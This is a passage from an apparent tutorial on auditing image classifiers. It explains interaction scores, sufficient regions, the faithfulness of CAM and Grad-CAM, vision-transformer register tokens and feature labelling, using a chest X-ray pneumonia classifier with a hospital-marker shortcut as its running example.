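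Participants who saw the graphs got 8.6 of 10 answers right on average, compared with 5.4 for those who saw I-GOS maps, 5.3 for those who saw Grad-CAM maps, and 5 expected from guessing. The graph group was also more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, while the other groups were about equally confident in both.

Another 40 students tried two reduced versions of the graph. In the full version, clicking on an answer highlighted the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. One reduced version left out this feature, and the other showed only the regions at the top. Students scored significantly lower with both than with the full version, though they still scored higher with the graph without clicking than with either kind of heatmap.

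The scores differed widely because the questions asked about confidence in partly covered images. A graph displays that confidence for similar coverings, whereas a heatmap displays no confidence values. According to the later review, the study focused on images with multiple explanations, which are the minority. The result is good evidence that people can learn about combinations from a suitable picture, but the students didn't look for faults in a model, and the graph's advantage might be smaller on ordinary images.

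Participants in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* also needed about 70% longer with graphs than with heatmaps. An earlier design failed because people spent most of their time matching patches in the question to patches in the graph. The highlighting raised accuracy from 66% to 86% and cut response times by 30%. Computing a graph with the widest search took 38 seconds per image on one graphics processor, compared with under 4 seconds for Grad-CAM. That is acceptable for a few dozen X-rays but slow for thousands.

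### What counts as enough

In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) use a different criterion from the 90% one. They call a region sufficient if the network gives it the same top label as the full image when a fixed colour covers everything else. They criticise structured attention graphs because a region can pass a confidence threshold even when another label ranks higher. This can happen when the network is unsure about the full image. If it is 40% confident in its label for that image, a region needs only 36% to meet the 90% criterion, and another class could have 50%.

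Their own criterion has the opposite weakness, because with a thousand classes the top label may have low confidence. In their example of a photograph labelled "tennis racket", two regions containing part of the racket were sufficient with a confidence of about 0.23, and so was part of the player's shorts, with 0.25. An auditor would want to know about the shorts, but also that the network was unsure about all three regions, so it makes sense to record both the label and the confidence.

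Chockler and colleagues prove that finding another minimal sufficient region is no easier than finding the first, and that an image can have exponentially many such regions. Practical tools therefore approximate, so finding only one region doesn't mean that only one exists. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) extends the search from square patches to superpixels (groups of similar neighbouring pixels) and builds explanations that cover many images.

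Some research instead looks for a complete set of regions, which is enough by itself to produce the label and changes the label when removed. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives algorithms for approximating one, and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies the same definitions to medical images. But in the example with A and B, the complete set is both regions together, whether the label requires both or just one of them. To distinguish these cases, an auditor still needs to know whether each region is sufficient by itself.

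A sufficient region may also mean nothing to the person looking at it. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), networks classified small photographs very accurately from 5% of the pixels, while people got 19.2% right, where guessing among the ten classes would get 10%. If the smallest sufficient region of an X-ray is a scatter of pixels, a radiologist can't judge whether it is a sign of disease. Finding such a region is still useful because it suggests that the network doesn't need the features a radiologist would look for.

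Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found that minimal sufficient pixel sets differ in size and position between architectures, and that misclassified images tend to have larger sets. The finding about misclassified images is a difference between averages, so a large set on a single X-ray would be at most weak evidence that the model had misclassified it.

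### Scoring pairs of regions

Another approach keeps the scores but adds one for each pair of regions:

interaction(A, B) = f(both) − f(only A) − f(only B) + f(neither)

The interaction score for two regions is the model's output with both present, minus its output with each one alone, plus its output with neither. If the output is 1 only when both regions are present, the score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If either region is enough to make the output 1, the score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If each region adds half a point, the score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. A positive score means the regions raise the output more together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative score means they can partly replace each other.

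In a real image, the answer depends on what else is visible. The Shapley Interaction Index therefore averages the difference over all sets of other regions, using weights like those of ordinary Shapley values. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) uses it for networks that take several kinds of input and adds a separate score for redundant information. To keep the calculation manageable, the method first selects features with high individual importance and considers only pairs of those.

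An auditor who takes this shortcut with an ordinary map could discard the pairs that matter. When A and B are both fully visible under "or", each has a gradient and an occlusion score of 0. Neither region would make a shortlist, although either one alone is enough to trigger the diagnosis.

Without a shortlist, the reviewer has to check all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n regions, which is 1,176 pairs for 49 patches and about 1.26 billion for the pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Combinations of three of the 49 patches add 18,424 more. Even 1,176 scores are hard to draw. Lines between all the pairs would cover the X-ray, and a separate heatmap of partners for every patch would give the reviewer 49 pictures.

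Adding the pair scores back into a single map brings back the original problem. When only pairs interact, a region's Shapley value is its effect alone plus half the sum of its interactions. This is 0 + ½ under "and" and 1 − ½ under "or", so the region scores ½ in both cases and the map can't be used to distinguish the two rules.

In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) detect pairs of interacting pixels from second derivatives of the logit, which measure how changing one pixel alters the effect of another. They merge the pairs into larger sets, usually within the outline of one object, and score each set as a whole. They report sparser and more faithful maps than earlier interaction methods on four families of networks. But they combine the scores of about five sets into one final saliency map, so a reader who sees two bright regions may not be able to tell whether they belong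 to the same set.

The method also seems better suited to "and" than to "or". Mehrotra and colleagues define a pair as interacting if its second derivative exceeds a positive threshold. The derivative is 1 for "and" (ab) but −1 for "or" (a + b − ab), so the definition excludes regions that can replace each other. They also require two separate sets to score at least as much together as the sum of their individual scores, but two interchangeable regions score less than that sum.

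Pairwise interactions are easier to display when each pair connects two different kinds of input. *MultiSHAP* (2025) computes a table of interactions between image patches and words for models that take both images and text. A reviewer with such a table could select a word in a question, such as "left", and see a heatmap of the patches that interact with it.

### How much do networks use arrangement?

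A map with one score per region would miss no effects of how regions combine or where they are if the network ignored both. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets that almost do this. A BagNet computes the evidence for a class separately for each small square of the image and averages the results, regardless of where the squares are. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was among the network's top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs.

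They also found signs that ordinary networks of the time worked similarly. When they scrambled photographs, keeping local textures but destroying the overall layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. In another experiment, they masked patches one at a time and then all together. For VGG-16, the sum of the separate effects closely tracked the joint effect when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between patches.

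Later work gives a more varied picture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut photographs into a grid, shuffled the pieces, and tested 12 networks and 20 people. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that some of them kept:

| Viewer | 3 by 3 grid shuffled | 6 by 6 grid shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% |
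| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images and text | 96% | 76% |
| People | 97% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks rely heavily on local shape, such as the outline of a part, whereas an influential 2019 experiment had suggested that they rely mainly on texture. This reliance on local shape also limits what shuffling can show about arrangement. A 6 by 6 grid cuts through more parts than a 3 by 3 grid and creates more artificial edges, so the drop to 28% doesn't come from misplaced parts alone. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) includes a control for this. When features inside a network traded places only with their neighbours, accuracy fell much less than when they moved across the whole image, so the scrambling itself was not the main cause of the larger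 drop.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner test. The researchers used an image generator to create pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it recognises both. Scores across 86 networks ranged from almost zero to nearly human. BagNets, which can't compare distant pieces, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the edges where pieces meet aren't enough to identify the pictures.

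Two transformers of the same design had similar accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs but very different scores on the anagrams. The one trained on labelled images scored 76.4% on the photographs and 23.6% on the anagrams. The other, a SigLIP model trained on images with text, scored 75.0% and 77.8%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't show whether a network uses arrangement, so an auditor has to test each network for this directly.

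There is less evidence for X-rays. Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on five medical collections, including one of chest X-rays, and found that shuffling generally reduced performance less than it did on photographs. But a classifier that works on shuffled X-rays isn't necessarily recognising diseased tissue, because a hospital's image style could also survive the shuffling. Zech and colleagues' network recognised that style from small regions. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), a network trained to name the collection a photograph came from did almost as well when the photograph's 16-pixel patches were shuffled.

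### Running the checks on the X-ray classifier

**Joint removal** needs four versions of the X-ray: one with the marker and the lung haze both visible, one with only the marker hidden, one with only the haze hidden, and one with both hidden. The logits from the earlier Shapley example (4, 2, 1 and 0) give an interaction of 4 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, the part of the logit that appears only when both regions are visible.

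The auditor should calculate the interaction between two regions from logits, because probabilities can show an interaction where there is none. If the logit starts at −4 and each region adds 2, the effects are additive. But the probabilities are 0.02 with neither region, 0.12 with either one alone and 0.50 with both, which gives an apparent interaction of 0.28.

An auditor can check all 45 pairs among ten selected patches with 56 runs of the network (one for the full image, ten for single patches and 45 for pairs). The selection should include suspected cues, such as the marker, even if they are dark on the map. Brendel and Bethge's masking experiment is a quicker screen. It compares the sum of the drops from masking many patches separately with the drop from masking them all together. They measured the correlation between the two, but an auditor should compare the values themselves, because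 the correlation would be perfect even if a strong interaction always made the joint drop twice the sum.

**Keep-only tests** show whether a region is enough on its own to produce a prediction. The auditor keeps the marker, blurs everything else and reads off the pneumonia probability. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a COVID-19 classifier trained on more than 10,000 X-rays. High-resolution maps sometimes highlighted a printed character in the corner, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the chest. When the researchers kept the character and blurred the chest, the network still predicted COVID-19 for some patients. After they removed these characters from the data, the classifiers generalised significantly better.

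The auditor should also run the model on the fully blurred image. If that image already gets a high pneumonia probability, a high probability with only the marker visible can't be attributed to the marker. The choice of what replaces the covered pixels can also change the output. Shitole and colleagues found small sufficient regions in more photographs when they blurred the rest than when they blacked it out. If the marker alone is enough for a high probability, the auditor still has to test the full X-ray with the marker removed, because the lungs may also be enough.

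**Swaps** test the effect of arrangement. If the marker is in the upper left corner, the auditor can exchange it with a patch of the same size from the upper right and see whether the logit changes. Unlike DeGrave and colleagues' exchange of markers between patients, this rearranges the image without changing its content. Mirroring the whole X-ray is a poor substitute because it also reverses the letter on the marker and moves the heart to the other side. Every cut leaves edges that could affect the logit, so the auditor should also swap two patches of plain background of the same size and compare the changes. If swapping the marker consistently causes a larger change across many X-rays, that is evidence that the marker's position affects the network's output.

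## Checking whether a highlighted place is one the model used

Auditors who mask or swap part of an X-ray have often chosen that part from a class activation map. The model may not have used the highlighted part, for two reasons. The calculation can give a high score to a position in the network's last layer that adds nothing to the logit. Even when the score is right, that position may hold information from a different part of the X-ray than the one the software colours.

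### From 100,352 activations to 49 scores

Suppose the pneumonia classifier is a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. For a 224 by 224 X-ray, its last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 positions, which makes 100,352 activations. Let Aₖ(p) be the activation of channel k at position p. As in DenseNet-121, the logit is a weighted sum of the channels' averages over all positions (global average pooling). With weights wₖ and an added constant b, the bias, it is:

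f(x) = b + Σₖ wₖ × [ (1/49) Σₚ Aₖ(p) ]

The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so the same logit is also:

f(x) = b + (1/49) Σₚ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p) ]

The part in square brackets is now one number per position, and this is the class activation map:

CAM(p) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p)

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* derives it this way, but sets the bias to 0 and sums over positions instead of averaging.

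Each of the 49 scores is the sum of 2,048 products, so positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they can among a pixel's colour channels.

CAM needs one weight per channel, and older networks such as VGG don't have that. They feed the last activation maps into fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every channel at every position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, got around this by using the average gradient of each channel as its weight. For a layer with 49 positions:

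αₖ = (1/49) Σₚ ∂f/∂Aₖ(p)

Grad-CAM(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(p))

The software runs the X-ray through the model to get the logit, then computes gradients back only as far as the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradients within each channel, uses those averages to weight the activation maps, adds the weighted maps together, and sets negative totals to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only features that raise the score of the class, and found that maps with negative values sometimes also highlighted other classes.

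For a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM gives the positive part of the CAM divided by 49. Global average pooling makes the gradient wₖ/49 at every position, so αₖ is also wₖ/49. The division makes no difference once the software rescales the map for display.

### The map redistributes the logit

The second formula for f(x) implies that the 49 CAM scores average exactly to the logit minus the bias. Chapagai and colleagues derive the same identity for their DenseNet-121, which has 10 by 10 positions because they used 320-pixel X-rays. They also compared the CAM with a rescaled Grad-CAM computed from gradients on eight X-rays. The two differed by at most 0.0000153, on maps with a peak of 31.25.

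Take a map with only four positions and scores of 8, 2, −2 and 0. The average is 2, so with a bias of −1 the logit is 1. A map with a score of 2 at all four positions gives the same logit. The maps differ in where the evidence lies, which the logit can't show, but they contain the same total amount of it. (Once Grad-CAM has replaced the −2 with 0, the first map averages 2.5, so the identity holds only for the full map.)

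Strong heat over a lung can't confirm a predicted pneumonia probability of 0.9, because a high logit always comes with high scores somewhere on the map, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. A reviewer who treats the probability and the heat as two pieces of evidence counts the same activations and weights twice. The location of the heat is extra information, though Chapagai and colleagues found it a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

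### One weight for a whole channel

If a network has no pooling step, Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong place because it averages the gradients. For example, a last layer might have one channel and two positions, with activations (2, 2) and gradients (1, 0). The logit is 1 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 2, all of it from the first position. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and multiplies both activations by that, which gives (1, 1). It highlights both positions equally, although changing the activation at the second would not change the logit.

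Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and proposed multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

HiResCAM(p) = Σₖ [ ∂f/∂Aₖ(p) ] × Aₖ(p)

In the example, this gives (2, 0), which is correct.

Averaging the gradients can also hide a place that the network uses. With activations of (2, 1) and gradients of (1, −1), the logit is 1 and both positions affect it. But the gradients average to 0, so the Grad-CAM map is blank, while HiResCAM gives (2, −1).

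Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact at the last convolutional layer of any network in which that layer feeds a single fully connected layer. Its scores are the products that the network adds up to get the logit. The proof doesn't extend to earlier layers or to networks with several fully connected layers, such as the standard VGG. For ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, which pool before the fully connected layer, they show that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer, so an auditor with a ResNet-50 gains nothing by switching between them at that layer.

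To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling. They report a distance of zero between HiResCAM and the locations the network used, but they define those locations by the same products, so this restates the proof. In a more informative comparison, they showed online workers 250 pairs of maps from the altered ResNet-34. Although Grad-CAM was less true to the network, the workers more often judged its map to be larger in 16 of 20 object classes and more focused on the object in 18. Grad-CAM also had a slightly higher localisation score, with 31.8% overlap with the labelled objects against 29.1% for HiResCAM.

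Grad-CAM can also make a network look worse than it is. In two examples from chest CT scans, it highlighted the heart and the body wall for findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A reviewer who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have wrongly reported that the network relied on a shortcut.

### Heat where the network has no input

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the fault on a network that could not use the bottom of the image. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which left activation maps of 14 by 14 positions. In the first fully connected layer, they permanently set to zero every weight attached to the bottom 9 rows of these maps. They traced the remaining connections back to the image and found that the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, 24% of the area, could not affect the output. The masked network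 still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% without the mask.

The test images had an animal in both the visible and the unseen part. One set had 100 composites, each made from the top 170 rows of one photograph and the bottom 54 rows of another showing the same kind of animal. The other set had 100 AI-generated images, each showing one animal stacked on another of its kind and cropped so that one was mostly in the unseen part.

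Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the heat in the unseen zone by squaring the map's values there, adding them up and taking the square root. They divided the result by the same quantity for the whole map. The table shows the average ratios, multiplied by 100.

| Method | What determines a channel's weight | Composites | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
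| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting active positions more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients, rescaled by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | Class score when only the channel's active areas stay visible | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in the class score without the channel | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | A search for weights whose map, used as a mask, keeps the class score high | 32.7 | 32.0 |
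| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern of variation in the activations | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each score is 100 times the square root of the unseen zone's share of the map's squared values, so it isn't a percentage of the heat. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49, because √(54/224) is 0.49. A score of 22.7 means the unseen zone holds about 5% of the squared values. Grad-CAM therefore put much less heat there than an even spread would, but any heat there is an error. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than an even spread.

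Every method except HiResCAM gives each channel one weight for the whole image. A channel that responds to fur gets a high weight because of the animal at the top, and the method applies that weight to the fur at the bottom too. HiResCAM scores zero because the gradients in the masked rows are zero.

The paper also proves a theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer, one pooling step and one fully connected layer. Its weights are random, except those attached to the lower half, which are zero. If the network has more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position has a positive lower bound that grows with the brightness of the patch there, even in the lower half, which the network does not use.

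This result is an average over all possible random networks, and a particular one may well show no heat at a given position in the unseen half. Random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum at each position averages zero. The average becomes positive only because Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero.

The experiment with the trained network is more convincing, but it tests only one network design, and its test images make the fault more likely to appear because the unseen zone contains just what the useful channels respond to. An ordinary photograph with grass at the bottom might show less heat there. A ResNet averages over positions before its fully connected layer, so nobody could mask half of the positions in this way, and the fault can't occur at its last layer. This weakens Taimeskhanov and colleagues' defense of the theorem's single fully connected layer,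 which is that most networks since ResNet end in one. The experiment does show that on a VGG-type network, a positive Grad-CAM score doesn't prove that the network used the place.

### A position in the last layer is not a position in the image

HiResCAM made the opposite error on the masked network. Its maps were blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% was hidden from the network. The maps therefore left out 82 rows that could affect the output.

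The reason is that each unit in a late layer responds to a much larger area, called its receptive field, than the software colours for it. A unit in the first layer of VGG covers 3 by 3 pixels, and a unit in the second layer combines 3 by 3 of those, so it covers 5 by 5 pixels. Each pooling step then doubles how much every later layer adds. By the last convolutional layer, the receptive field is 196 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, but the software stretches the 14 by 14 map over the image and colours an area only about 16 pixels wide for each unit. The lowest row of units that Taimeskhanov and colleagues left connected is centred near pixel row 72, so its receptive fields reach down to row 170, where the unseen zone begins.

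In a ResNet-50, the receptive field of a unit in the last layer is more than 400 pixels wide, so each of the 49 positions can respond to any part of a 224-pixel X-ray. Suppose the units over the left lung become more active when there is a marker in the upper right corner. The CAM would highlight the lung. It would correctly calculate how much those activations contributed to the logit, but the marker would have caused the increase.

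Selvaraju and colleagues assume that convolutional layers retain spatial information. This is often reasonable, because units tend to respond most to the middle of their receptive field, but training doesn't require it. In a network with global average pooling, shuffling the 49 positions of the last layer, with all the channels moved together, would not change the logit. BagNets, described earlier, avoid the problem because the score at each position can depend only on a square 33 pixels wide.

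### Tokens that no longer describe their patch

In a vision transformer, a highlighted location is an even less reliable guide to which part of the image the model used. The network cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a token, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Many designs add a class token, which belongs to no patch, and use it for the final prediction. Attention mixes the tokens in every layer, so the token for a patch of lung can contain information about the marker after a single layer.

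Chapagai and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the patch tokens of a transformer trained on chest X-rays. They divided the share of the heat that fell on the chest by the chest's share of the image, so an even spread would give 1. The median ratio was between 0.98 and 1.21 across hospitals, for both correct and wrong positive findings, compared with 1.55 to 1.67 for the DenseNet-121. The transformer's Grad-CAM results also correlated only weakly with those from LIME and SHAP (0.08 to 0.22), which agreed much better with each other (0.51 to 0.62). A Grad-CAM map of this transformer therefore gave little idea of which parts of the image the model used.

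Some tokens lose most of their connection to their patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels. In its largest version, about 2% of the patch tokens had a norm (the length of the token's list of numbers, treated as a vector) roughly ten times that of the others. These tokens usually sat on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

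The researchers then trained simple linear models to find out what the tokens contained. The models identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. They also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens. But high-norm tokens were better for classifying the whole image. On a set of aircraft photographs, a classifier given one high-norm token identified the type of aircraft 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for one ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

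They tested this by training networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any patch. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and so did the bright spots they had caused on attention maps.

A chest X-ray often has plain black areas beside the patient. If a transformer used the token for one of these areas as storage, a map might be bright there, and an auditor looking for shortcuts might suspect the model of relying on something in that part of the image. These studies used mostly everyday photographs, so it is still unclear whether this happens in X-ray transformers.

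Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on more networks in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* They confirmed that high-norm tokens in the largest DINOv2 hold little local information and much global information. Darcet and colleagues had linked such tokens to network size, but the new study found them in smaller networks too. Two transformers with a hierarchical design behaved differently. In one of them, PVT-b2, high-norm tokens revealed their position every time, while ordinary tokens did so only 37.8% of the time. An auditor can't assume that a high-norm token has lost information about its location without testing that network.

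### What an attention map shows about location

Baxevanakis and colleagues define an attention map as the weights between the class token and each patch token in the last layer, averaged over the layer's attention heads (parallel sets of attention weights). The map shows which tokens the class token draws on directly in that layer. An auditor can use it to pick places to test, but there are several reasons not to treat it as a map of the evidence the model used.

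A token's effect on the logit depends on its contents as well as its weight, so a token with a large weight can have a small effect. Suppose the marker's token has a weight of 0.6 and contents that would add 0.5 points to the logit at full weight, while a lung token has a weight of 0.1 and contents that would add 8 points. The marker is six times as bright on the map, but to a first approximation it adds 0.3 points and the lung token adds 0.8.

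The attention map is also the same whichever output the auditor wants to explain, so the auditor can't use it to separate evidence for pneumonia from evidence for heart failure. Averaging over heads can hide a strong connection. If one head out of twelve puts a weight of 0.9 on the marker and the others put none, the map shows 0.075.

Removing high-norm tokens from the picture doesn't solve the problem either. Darcet and colleagues treated bright spots on attention maps and high-norm tokens as the same thing, which was accurate for the largest DINOv2 model. But in the next size down, Baxevanakis and colleagues found a dominant spot on the attention map at a token with an ordinary norm.

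The most direct evidence that attention maps don't reliably show which places a model used comes from moving the bright spot. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP, a transformer trained on images with text. They found fewer than ten units in one layer that were consistently very active at these tokens. For each unit, they copied its highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the unit's activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the peak of the class token's attention moved to the chosen patch, and the researchers could also arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart.

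They also moved the activity to an extra token outside the image. The attention maps became cleaner, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3% for one size of the network and 76.4% for another. When they set the units to zero without moving their activity, accuracy fell by about 20%. This shows that accuracy depended on the stored information but not on storing it at that patch.

The network may even have largely discarded the contents of a bright patch. Jiang and colleagues used this effect to protect the network from typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object makes a classifier mislabel it. They moved the high-norm tokens onto the written word, which hid it from the rest of the network and improved robustness by 43%. The word could then be the brightest part of an attention map while having little effect on the label.

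### Altering the highlighted place and a matched place

To find out whether the network uses a highlighted place, the auditor has to change the pixels there and measure how the logit changes, whichever map they started from. As with the swaps described earlier, the edit itself can change the logit, so the auditor also needs to make the same edit at a matched place that is dark on the map, for comparison.

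The matched place should be the same size as the highlighted one, similar in brightness and texture, and about as far from the edge of the image. For a marker in one upper corner, it could be a small label elsewhere on the border. For haze in one lung, it could be a similar area of the other lung. The auditor should choose both places before looking at any logits and fill them the same way.

If blurring the highlighted place lowers the logit by 1.2 points and blurring the matched place lowers it by 1.1, the highlighted place has barely more effect than the matched one. If the second drop is only 0.1, the network probably uses the highlighted place. One X-ray isn't enough to decide, so the auditor should repeat the comparison on a few hundred and report the average difference and how often the highlighted place had the larger effect.

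If neither edit changes the logit, the highlight may reflect information from elsewhere in the input, carried by a wide receptive field or held in a token the model uses for storage. The auditor can widen the edited area step by step and use the joint removal described earlier to look for a second cue that is enough by itself to maintain the logit.

With a transformer, the auditor has to edit the X-ray rather than the attention weights or the tokens, because deleting a storage token could change the logit a great deal without showing whether the model used the background patch the token came from.

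## Reading pictures of internal features

Auditors can also make pictures of a single unit or channel inside a model, such as a last-layer channel of the pneumonia classifier that is active at the hospital marker. An auditor can show that the classifier has a shortcut by showing that this channel detects markers and raises the pneumonia logit. Both claims need evidence, but most pictures of channels address only the first.

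### Labelling a channel

A single activation map isn't enough to determine what a channel responds to, so auditors usually run the model on a large collection of images and look at the five or ten that activate the channel most. If all of these top-activating examples contain a letter R, the auditor may label the channel "R marker".

The ten images that activate a channel most, out of 100,000, are a tiny and extreme sample. Suppose the channel's average activation is 10 on 100 X-rays with one hospital's marker, 1 on 20,000 X-rays with some other bright object near the border, and 0 on the rest. The top ten all show the marker. If the channel's weight for pneumonia is 0.2, it adds 2 points to the pneumonia logit for each of the 100 X-rays and 0.2 points for each of the 20,000. An auditor who sees only the top ten misses the other bright objects, which add 4,000 points in total, compared with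 200 from the marker.

The top ten X-rays also leave out any R markers that don't activate the channel. Half of the R markers in the collection might not activate it, which would make the label wrong or too broad, but an auditor would have to search for those X-rays separately.

To make an optimised image, also known as a feature visualisation, the software starts from noise or a real image, computes the gradient of the channel's activation with respect to every pixel, changes the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats. The result doesn't depend on which images are in the collection, and it can separate things that appear together in photographs. In one example from *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), the activation map covered both a cougar and some wires, while the optimised image showed that the channel responded to the wires.

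Optimising an image to activate one channel of an ordinary network often changes the pixels in ways that look like noise to people. Singla and Feizi used a robust network, one trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because its optimised images are easier to recognise. Even a clear image shows only one way to activate the channel very strongly. The channel may also respond moderately to many other things, or strongly to something quite different.

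The auditor has to calculate the channel's effect on the output separately. In the last layer of a DenseNet, this effect is the channel's average activation times its weight for pneumonia, so a channel that detects the marker perfectly would barely affect the pneumonia score if its weight were near zero. For a channel in an earlier layer, the auditor has to change its activation and rerun the rest of the network.

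### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi used activation maps to look for spurious cues in ImageNet classifiers. They chose 232 classes, mostly ones on which several models did unusually well or badly. For each class, they took the robust network's 2,048 last-layer channels, multiplied each channel's average activation by its weight for the class, and kept the five channels with the highest products. This gave 1,160 class-feature pairs.

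Five crowd workers judged each combination of class and feature. They saw the five images that most activated the feature, along with activation maps and optimised versions of those images, next to a definition and photographs of the class. They decided whether the highlighted attribute belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, the workers labelled 160 features spurious (separate objects or background) and 1,000 core (part of the main object). Ninety-three classes had at least one spurious feature, and all five features were spurious for space bar, miniskirt and seat belt.

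Singla and Feizi then tested whether these labels held beyond the five images. For each feature, they collected the 65 images of the class with the highest activations, about 5% of its training images. Workers compared the maps for the five images with the highest activations in this set with the maps for the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), the majority answered that both groups of maps focused on the same attribute. This result supports using the labels for all 65 images, but it provides little evidence about the other 95% of the class or about images of other classes, where the channel might respond to something else.

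The features came from a robust network, but the audited classifiers were ordinary ones, so the maps could only suggest what to test. Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions and measured the drop in accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of drake (male duck) images. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

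In 34 of the 93 classes, adding noise to some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than adding noise to some core feature. This criterion is loose because it can compare the most damaging spurious feature with the least damaging core one. On average across classes, noise on spurious regions reduced the accuracy of four standard networks about as much as noise on core regions.

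The fourth and fifth most important features of a class were spurious more often than the top three, so Singla and Feizi suggest inspecting more than five features per class. They also warn that the method may miss cues that aren't tied to a location in the image.

### One unit with several labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the label for a unit can depend on which dataset the examples come from. They looked at the sentences that most activated unit 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages used for a question-answering test, they described events on particular dates. In novels, they were about people taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

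Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were those that activated a unit most strongly or were chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across four collections of sentences, each unit averaged 2.5 distinct patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all the units. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top-activating examples for these directions. A coherent set is weak evidence that a unit has a special role in the network, since an arbitrary mixture of units can produce one just as well.

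Part of their explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the extreme of any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also covers only a narrow range of sentences, so the kind of sentence found at the extreme differs between collections. Some units did show a trend over their whole range of activation. Among the Quora questions, for example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of unit 275 rose. Top-activating examples would probably not reveal this, because people rarely notice a word that is missing.

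For the X-ray classifier, the auditor should collect top-activating examples from each hospital separately. If a channel responds to any bright shape, its top examples might show markers at one hospital and pacemakers at another. The auditor should also look at examples with moderate and weak activations, and at the top examples for a few random directions.

### The Activation Atlas

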